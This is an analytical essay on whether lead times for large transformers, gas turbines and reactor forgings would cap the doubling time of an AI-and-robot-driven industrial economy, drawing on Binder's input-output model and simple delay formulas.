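Engines, fuel cells and solar power need no reactor vessels, and an economy that wants nuclear power can build smaller reactors. NuScale's modules produce 77 megawatts each and have much narrower vessels than a large reactor. In October 2026 NuScale signed a contract with Doosan for an upper vessel (World Nuclear News, *Doosan to manufacture upper reactor vessel for NuScale SMR*, 2026). Doosan already owns one of the world's largest presses, so the smaller reactor has not yet brought a new forge into the market.

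Small reactors also require more reactor vessels for the same output. The Swedish company Studsvik has chosen GE Vernova Hitachi and Samsung C&T for a 1.2 GW project (Patel, 2026, *Studsvik Selects GE Vernova Hitachi, Samsung C&T for 1.2-GW Swedish BWRX-300 Project*). The project needs four 300 MW reactors, whereas one large reactor could provide the same capacity.

Makers can also weld a big vessel from smaller pieces, an established and approved method. US firms in the 1970s had 8,000-tonne presses and 300-tonne ingots, according to the World Nuclear Association. Reactors of that generation used about 2,000 tonnes of forgings, and the newer EPR and AP1000 use about twice that. Reactor companies prefer large single pieces because inspectors must check every weld throughout the plant's life, so part of the demand for giant presses is a design preference. *Advancing Nuclear Component Manufacturing*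 (Talamantes-Silva, 2023) reports that Sheffield Forgemasters' existing 10,000-tonne press can make rings about 5 metres across from ingots of up to 285 tonnes. That is wide enough for many large vessels if the rings are short.

More rings mean more welding, and ordinary methods are slow. According to Talamantes-Silva, who directs research at Sheffield Forgemasters, a narrow-gap arc welder needs about 90 passes, which take months, while an electron beam needs one, which takes hours. The beam melts the joint through its whole thickness, but it needs a vacuum. The company developed a version that creates a vacuum only around the joint, so the vessel doesn't have to fit in a chamber.

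In February 2024 Sheffield Forgemasters completed a full-size demonstration vessel for a small reactor, 3 metres across with walls 200 millimetres thick, according to its *From Months to Hours*. The company says its team finished four welds in under 24 hours, work that usually takes a year. The year probably includes inspection and heat treatment between passes, whereas the 24 hours seem to cover only the welding, so the comparison overstates the time saved.

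The vessel was only a demonstration. Talamantes-Silva's slides, from four months earlier, listed finding a vendor, testing in a reactor and entering service as remaining steps, and named acceptance by codes and standards as a challenge. In the US, Kairos Power assembled a non-nuclear test vessel using electron beam welding in 2025, according to POWER Magazine's *Electron Beam Welding*. Researchers are still working out how to repair and inspect such welds.

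Pressing parts from metal powder could replace some forgings. Workers fill a shaped steel capsule with powder, pump out the air and seal it. A hot, high-pressure chamber then squeezes the powder into solid metal. Albert's *Advanced Manufacturing and Materials Qualification* gives the largest such chamber as 72 inches (1.8 metres) wide, which is too narrow for most reactor vessels. EPRI, where Albert works, got round this limit by making a two-thirds-scale vessel head in two halves to be welded together.

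Powder-made parts are further from approval than electron-beam welding of conventional forgings, because the material itself is new. In *PM-HIP for Nuclear*, Gandy (2023) found that the American nuclear code recognised one powder-made stainless steel but not the steel used for reactor vessels, and he estimated that winning acceptance would take three to five years. Powder supply is another limit. Four parts for one NuScale reactor would need about 45 tonnes, so 12 reactors a year would need about 540 tonnes, which Gandy expected to strain the industry.

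A US group is planning a chamber 4.05 metres wide, which Gandy expected to cost more than $200 million. The ATLAS PM-HIP Consortium's *ATLAS PM HIP Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the end of 2030 as the date for its first part. Japan Steel Works needed about five years to triple its forging capacity, and this project would take at least that long to make one part. But researchers in Britain and the US aim to use the process to cut the time to make a small reactor's vessel from about two and a half years to under 12 months, according to the University of Sheffield's *Building Confidence in Powder Metallurgy*.

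### One gigawatt, supplied two ways

A data centre that needs 1 GW could take power from a new combined-cycle plant through the grid, or run its own engines with no grid connection. The table uses engines of 4.25 MW each, with a fifth more engines than needed as spares, and applies Saville's count of transformers per 100 MW to both sites. Battery capacity is half the site's demand, close to the average that Liberty Energy, a supplier of on-site power, reports for its data-centre customers.

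| | Large turbines and the grid | Engines on site |
|---|---|---|
| Main machines | 2 gas turbines and 1 steam turbine, 340 MW each | about 280 engines |
| Large rotor forgings | about 36 discs, 1 steam turbine rotor, 3 generator shafts | none |
| First-row turbine blades | about 180 | none, apart from small turbocharger parts |
| Large transformers | 3 step-up units and 20–40 at the site | none |
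| Medium-voltage transformers | 200–500 | 200–500, and about 125 for the batteries |
| Batteries | optional | 500 MW, about 260 containers |
| Gas burned | 100 | about 138 |

The engine route avoids every large machine in the floor claim but still needs core steel for its small transformers. By the weight rule, a 2.5-megavolt-ampere transformer needs about 3.6 times as much steel and copper per megavolt-ampere as a 400-megavolt-ampere one. Removing the step-up and substation transformers (assuming 75 megavolt-amperes for the substation units) therefore saves only about 60 percent of the transformer material. The batteries' own transformers would use up about a third of that saving.

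The extra gas is cheap for an AI company. Over a year it comes to about 18 million British thermal units per kilowatt, or about $73 million for the whole site at $4 per million units. Thomas puts the yearly revenue of such a data centre at $10 billion to $12 billion. An ordinary factory earns far less from each megawatt and might prefer to wait for a large turbine. In an economy short of large turbines, the choice would depend on whether it is easier to produce 38 percent more gas, including the extra wells and pipelines, than to produce the turbines.

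### Do the substitutes run into the same shortages?

Some substitutes depend on the same suppliers as the large machines. Aeroderivative turbines need single-crystal blades from the foundries that also supply large turbines and airliner engines. Smaller transformers need the same steel as large ones, and small reactors so far use the same forges as large reactors. Buying these substitutes therefore mostly shifts the wait to the shared suppliers.

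Engines, fuel cells and solar panels come from different factories, so they add to what industry can build. Those factories have queues too, but some are expanding faster. INNIO plans to raise its engine production from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to 10 GW a year in 2030, which implies a doubling time of 3.3 years, half that of GE Vernova's turbine plan. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 makers with large off-grid data-centre orders in 2025 and 22 a year later.

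Industry could supply far more engines than those plans call for. Car and truck makers build roughly 80 million combustion engines a year. At about 100 kilowatts each, that is 8,000 GW, over a hundred times the yearly output of gas turbines. A car engine would wear out within months of running constantly at high load, so it would be a poor way to power a city. But Enchanted Rock already sells half-megawatt generators built around a 21.9-litre V12 gas engine, and the casting and machining plants that make vehicle engines could make sturdier ones.

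Holbrook and colleagues expect the next shortage to be in the equipment between the generators and the load, especially transformers and medium-voltage switchgear. Nearly every substitute needs this equipment, and data centres buy the same models for their own buildings. The US is already short of three-phase pad-mounted transformers, but these are small and built to repeated designs, and their makers can open a plant in one to three years.

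## From lead times to a doubling time

Even if industry could not do without large transformers, turbines and forgings, and robots could not make them any sooner, the floor claim would still need its fourth premise, that industry as a whole cannot double faster than this equipment can. That premise may fail if the equipment is a small part of industry, because its makers can then start on it early. How much the early start slows growth depends on how fast a robot economy would grow without delays.

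### Estimates of about a year

In a study for Forethought that they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar estimated the doubling time in two ways. They first compared the value that US manufacturing added in 2022 with the value of its machines and buildings. The value added was a little under half as large, so investing all of it in new machines and buildings would double the stock in about two years. They lowered this estimate to a year or less to account for factories running day and night under better management.

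They then asked how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would do so in five months. But more robots need more factories, and a factory normally takes one to two years to build. Doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks, which they count as a 50-fold speed-up. They thought the penalty for hurrying would be small at a doubling time of around two years. They halved the result because AI would do the engineering and management that robot makers now pay for. They put less weight on this method, and an error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising.

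Binder's estimate rests on much more data. In the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He adds data on the machines and buildings each industry owns, and on how fast they wear out. The model is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of 398 industries. Ax is the material and energy those industries use up, Dx replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment and buildings they need to grow at rate g. Nothing is left for people to consume. At a low g the economy would have goods to spare. The highest g at which every industry can still supply all the others is the maximum growth rate, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate.

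The doubling time depends strongly on how many hours a week factories run. The table gives Binder's doubling times in years, before any delays. The middle column includes a $30,000 robot body and computers to run it, and the last column assumes both cost ten times as much.

| Factory hours | Free labour | Robots and computers | Ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full use of existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
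| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the bottom two rows. Machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17 percent of its output, and construction from 4.7 to almost 20 percent. A simpler version of the model, run on other rich countries' data with free labour and current factory hours, gives an average doubling time of 1.3 years, with Germany the slowest at 1.8 years.

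Without fossil fuels, growth would be much slower. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. With nuclear power, the doubling time is 1.4 years. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power. Whether that is right depends on how Binder sized the batteries, which is unclear. Batteries that hold four hours of the panels' full output could supply their average output, which is 18 percent of full, for about 22 hours, but batteries that hold four hours of average demand would not last a night.

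Consumption slows growth too. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months.

### Delays in Binder's model

The materials in a factory produce nothing until it is finished. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, output grows nearly fivefold in two years. If factories take two years to build, the economy has to set aside materials today for needs nearly five times its present ones.

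Binder gives buildings and other structures one delay and all equipment another, then recalculates the growth rate. These are his results as doubling times in years, assuming factories run round the clock with normal downtime.

| Equipment delay | No delay for structures | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| About 5 weeks | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
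| 3 months | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The longest delays in the table slow growth about as much as the switch to solar power does. For his summary, Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures, and doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels. Output then doubles in 1.2 years with normal downtime and in nine months with none.

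His delays are shorter than the time a project takes because builders add materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, the average part of it waits about six months. His six-month delay for structures therefore implies a year of building, which is what Denain and Rivière report for an ordinary Chinese factory. His one-month delay for equipment implies about two months from first work to installation.

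Heavy equipment takes much longer than that. A large transformer takes about a year if suppliers deliver promptly. Halving that, as Binder does, gives a six-month delay, the longest in his table. A large gas turbine takes 9 to 18 months, which gives a delay of about five to nine months. A reactor vessel takes two to three years, which puts its delay well outside the table's range.

But his figure is an average over all equipment, most of which is trucks, computers and standard machines. Suppose 5 percent of equipment has a nine-month delay and the rest has one month. The average rises from 1 month to 1.4, which lowers the growth rate by about 1 percent according to his table. The average would be misleading if a few items had delays of several years, because the effect of waiting compounds.

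In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaced the two averages with a separate delay for each industry, such as three months for power transformers and twelve for ships. Assuming the fastest demonstrated building times and no time for permits, he got a growth rate of 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 using the two averages.

Binder left order backlogs out of these delays, because multi-year waits for turbines and transformers "reflect queue depth, not build time". That is right for steady growth, because an order waiting in a queue uses no steel, factory space or labour and so doesn't hold back anything else. Three months is also close to the three to five months that a large transformer spends in the factory. That figure leaves out the wait for core steel and copper wire, but those industries have their own delays in the model.

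### Why a small delayed share costs little

A simpler formula shows what happens when only some equipment is slow. Let k be the years of output an economy must invest to add one unit of yearly capacity. If nothing is delayed and nothing wears out, an economy that reinvests everything grows at a rate g = 1/k. With k = 1.43, g is 0.70 a year and output doubles in one year, close to Binder's result for full use of existing shifts.

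Now suppose a share s of the new capital needs its materials and work L years before it comes into use. In those L years the economy grows by a factor of e^(gL), so makers have to work today on equipment for that much larger economy. The growth rate then satisfies

g × k × [(1 − s) + s × e^(gL)] = 1

Solving for g gives these doubling times in years, for k = 1.43:

| Delay L | 2% of capital delayed | 10% delayed | All capital delayed |
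|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 8 years | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Even if everything had a four-year lead time, output would double in 2.7 years. If only 2 percent did, the delay would add about two months to each doubling.

Keeping the slowdown that small takes a large effort. If 2 percent of capital takes four years to arrive, the economy grows at 0.59 a year and is 10.5 times as large by the time that equipment is delivered. Makers must therefore work on 10.5 times as much of it as current growth requires. The slow equipment then takes 18 percent of all investment, since 0.02 × 10.5 is 0.21 and the ordinary capital adds 0.98. An economy can invest that much, but makers would have to build far ahead of demand, and today's transformer makers wait for firm orders before they build.

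A delay lengthens the doubling time by a larger proportion when the economy grows faster. Binder argues in the third part that methods suited to cheap robot labour could raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year. At a rate of 1, output would double in about eight months without delays, and a four-year delay on 2 percent of capital would lengthen that to eleven months. But if people consumed half of all output, the doubling time would be 2.0 years without delays, and a four-year delay on 10 percent of capital would raise it to 2.4 years.

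### How large the delayed share is

The detailed US input-output tables list transformers and turbines as separate industries but group forging with stamping. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the tables, also produces investment figures in broader categories, which CEIC and DBnomics republish. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* shows US businesses investing in electrical transmission, distribution and industrial apparatus at a rate of $57.7 billion a year at the end of 2024, in 2017 prices. DBnomics' *Real Private Fixed Investment in Equipment by Type, Chained Dollars* puts investment in engines and turbines at $8.8 billion in 2024, down from $12.7 billion in 2007.

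US businesses invest roughly $2 trillion a year in buildings and equipment, so the two categories make up 2.9 and 0.4 percent of that. Both cover more than the machines in the floor claim, since the larger one includes switchgear and industrial controls and the smaller one includes diesel engines. An undated page, Mewayz's *NAICS 335311*, gives US transformer makers' sales as $9.6 billion, which would be about 0.5 percent. That figure includes small transformers but leaves out imports, which supply most of the large ones. Forgings don't appear because businesses buy them inside other machines.

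The formula uses a share of the capital stock, not of yearly spending, and long-lived equipment makes up a larger share of the stock. If transformers and turbines wear out at 2.5 percent a year and the average asset at 7 percent, and both stocks grow 2 percent a year, a dollar of yearly spending on transformers or turbines supports twice as much stock as a dollar spent on the average asset. On that basis, the two broad categories together make up at most about 7 percent of business capital.

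Estimating the figure from equipment costs gives a lower result. The US has roughly 1,300 GW of generating capacity. Supplying all of it with gas turbines at $600 per kilowatt would cost $780 billion, or 2.3 percent of the $34 trillion of capital in Binder's model. Transformers at several voltages might add another half a percentage point. A growing robot economy would need more, because making metals and machinery takes several times as much electricity per dollar as the average US business uses. A share of 2 to 10 percent therefore seems reasonable, with the top of the range applying only to an economy that runs on gas and uses no substitutes.

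Setting L to four years is pessimistic, since every machine in the floor claim takes less time than that to build. Four years would be fair only if L also included the time needed to build the factory that makes the machine, and that chain of delays needs its own calculation.

### Machines that help to make themselves

A transformer factory runs on power that has passed through transformers, and a forging press contains large forged parts. If a machine is needed to make more of itself, its makers have to set aside some of the machines to avoid a delay, because setting aside other goods isn't enough.

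Let a be the years of its own output that an industry must use up to add one unit of yearly capacity, and let L be the expansion time. If the industry puts all its output into expanding itself, its growth rate satisfies

a × g × e^(gL) = 1

Binder uses a formula of the same form in his third part to explain why delays hurt more at high growth rates. Growth depends mostly on a when L is short and mostly on L when L is long, so with a long L even a tenfold cut in a helps only modestly. The table gives doubling times in years.

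| Own output needed (a) | L = 1 year | L = 3 years | L = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

So an expansion time of three years could mean doubling in six months or in two years, depending on a. Nobody seems to have measured a for heavy equipment, but we can guess its value.

For large transformers, *a* is probably 0.01 or less. Siemens Energy's plant in Charlotte will make 57 units a year, so for *a* to reach 0.01, the plant and its suppliers would have to use more than half the capacity of one unit. One large unit can carry the power for a small city, while a factory that stacks steel and winds copper draws perhaps 10 or 20 megawatts. Its steel and copper suppliers draw more, but not hundreds of megawatts to supply 57 transformers. The same argument applies to gas turbines, because one turbine produces far more power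 than its manufacture consumes.

All this assumes that makers put their whole output into expansion, but most transformers have to go to other customers. If industry doubles every year and expansion takes three years, makers have to keep a share of a × 0.69 × 8 of their output for expansion. That is between 5 and 6 percent at a = 0.01, and nearly all of it at a = 0.18.

Large forgings come closer to that limit. A press of 14,000 tonnes, with its furnaces and giant lathes, might contain 20 very large castings and forgings. Japan Steel Works' two presses can make about 12 reactor sets a year, or perhaps 90 very large forgings per press, which puts *a* near 0.2. Doubling would then take about a year if expansion takes three years, and a year and a half if it takes the five years that Japan Steel Works needed. Both figures again assume that forges make only equipment for more forges. If only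 half of their output could go to that equipment, *a* would in effect be 0.4, and doubling would take 1.4 or 1.9 years.

Forgings are therefore the most likely of the three kinds of equipment to set a minimum doubling time, which would be between one and two years. This estimate relies on a guess at how many forgings a press contains, and makers could weld some of those parts from smaller pieces. Most large presses are also underused now, so forgings would not limit growth until demand had grown severalfold.

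Giant machine tools pose a similar problem. Suppose making a large lathe takes three months of work on a similar lathe, so a is 0.25. With an expansion time of three years, the number of lathes could double in 1.1 years if they were used only to make more lathes.

### A delayed start

The calculations so far assume that the economy has been growing fast for years and that makers began their new factories on time, which today's makers have not done. For the first L years after a decision to expand, output depends on capacity already under construction.

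If an industry with a three-year expansion time is to double its output every year, its capacity must grow eightfold in three years, so it must always have seven times its existing capacity under construction. For comparison, GE Vernova plans to raise its gas turbine output by half by 2030. If robots cut the expansion time to 14 months, as they did in the most favourable of the factory cases above, capacity would grow 2.2-fold in that time, so the industry would need only 1.2 times its existing capacity under construction.

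Binder's own transition results show a slow start for a different reason. He imagines that AI able to do all human work arrives today and that a planner divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. The planner soon runs short of machine tools. Electricity is even slower to expand because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital. In his results, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

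These results come from a planner looking for the best path, so they are closer to a best case than to a forecast. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly complained that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

Heavy equipment could make the start slower than Binder's four years. Suppose transformer makers produce 5.5 percent of the existing stock each year, 2.5 percent to replace old units and 3 percent to expand the grid. Suppose also that they decide to expand today, but their output stays flat for the three years it takes to build new factories and then doubles every year. To do this, they must start building new capacity equal to seven times their present capacity within those three years.

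| Year | Transformers made (% of today's stock) | Stock at year's end (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5.5 a year | 109 |
| 4 | 11 | 118 |
| 5 | 22 | 137 |
| 6 | 44 | 179 |
| 7 | 88 | 264 |
| 8 | 176 | 438 |

The stock first doubles after about six and a quarter years, two years later than Binder's electricity output does. It doubles again only a year and a half after that. If the expansion time were 14 months, the first doubling would come after about four and a half years, roughly in line with his result.

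Using the grid's spare capacity would shorten the wait. US electricity demand averages roughly 60 percent of its yearly peak, and robots can work at night. If factories drew their power when other demand is low, the same transformers could carry perhaps 50 percent more electricity. Electricity use could then double with only a third more transformers, which would take just under five years according to the table. Generators would also have to run harder, and the fuel supply would have to keep up.

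A long expansion time also slows growth if investors fund expansion in steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes this argument about the computing power used to train AI. Few investors will pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They pay for a tenfold increase, look at the results and decide whether to continue, so each step takes longer when data centres and chip factories take longer to build.

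The same reasoning applies to transformer factories. If makers start each expansion only after the previous one has opened, the doubling time is the expansion time L divided by the number of doublings in each step. If L is three years, doubling capacity at each step gives a doubling time of three years, while growing eightfold gives one year. Makers that remember 2002 will prefer small steps at first. This is the strongest form of delay in the floor claim, but it comes from caution and would fade if each new factory sold out before it opened.

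### Hidden machines, fixed needs and long chains

Binder's tables give more detail on what industries buy than on the equipment they own. He takes each industry's capital per dollar of output from one of about 70 broader groups. The model therefore assigns transformer makers the same figure as all other makers of electrical equipment, including light fittings and household appliances, even if transformer plants need twice as much capital per dollar as appliance plants.

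For steady growth this matters little unless the error is very large, because transformers are a small share of capital. It matters more for the start, where Binder uses a simplified version of the tables with only 71 industries. That version can treat dishwasher factories as if they could make transformers, and lawnmower factories as if they could make turbines, so it probably understates how long the first doubling takes. The individual machines within these groups that the tables don't show separately, such as the largest presses, are also the most likely to have a high value of a.

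Some economists doubt that an economy can grow faster than its slowest part allows. Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a set of tasks that complement one another, so that "total output is constrained by the weakest links". When they halt further automation in the model, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though the machines doing the already automated tasks keep improving rapidly. By this argument, if industry needs a fixed number of transformers and turbines per factory, cheap robots can't make up for a shortage of either.

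But the delay formula already assumes fixed needs, with no substitute for a transformer, and it still gives a doubling time of 1.2 years when 2 percent of capital has a four-year delay. The slower the supply of the most limiting input can grow, the more it holds industry back, but a long delay doesn't stop makers from starting more units each year. Fixed needs make the start of the expansion harder, because an economy that began too few transformer factories three years ago can't fix the shortage by spending more now. Buyers can get round some of these shortages, as data centre developers have by ordering engines.

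The most serious objection is that delays add up along a chain. Saville says the bottlenecks in the AI build-out are nested, whereas the Manhattan Project had only one. A new grid needs transformers, which need a factory, which needs special machines, which need another factory.

The chain does lengthen the delay. Going by the Charlotte plant, a transformer factory costs about as much as 0.53 years of its own output. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, makers have to pay for factories three years before they need them, and by then needs will be six times as large. They would therefore spend 0.53 × 0.6 × 6, or about 1.9, times as much on new transformer factories as the transformers cost. The ratio is this high because the economy grows so much during the three-year wait.

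If buyers also order the transformers a year ahead, which multiplies the cost by 1.8, each dollar of transformers needed for today's growth takes up 1.8 × 2.9, or about $5.30, of current output. A single delay of 2.8 years would have the same effect. With transformers at 2 percent of capital, the doubling time would be 1.1 years. If the factories cost twice as much, the equivalent delay would be 3.6 years, so a four-year L roughly covers a transformer and the factory that makes it.

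Further links in the supply chain would lengthen the delay again, by an amount that depends on the suppliers. Many of them make ordinary machine tools, cranes and furnaces, and can expand in a year or so. If every factory in the economy took three years to expand, the delayed share s would be 100 percent and the doubling time would be 2.4 years. That is close to the two and a half to three years that heavy equipment makers managed in past booms with human workers.
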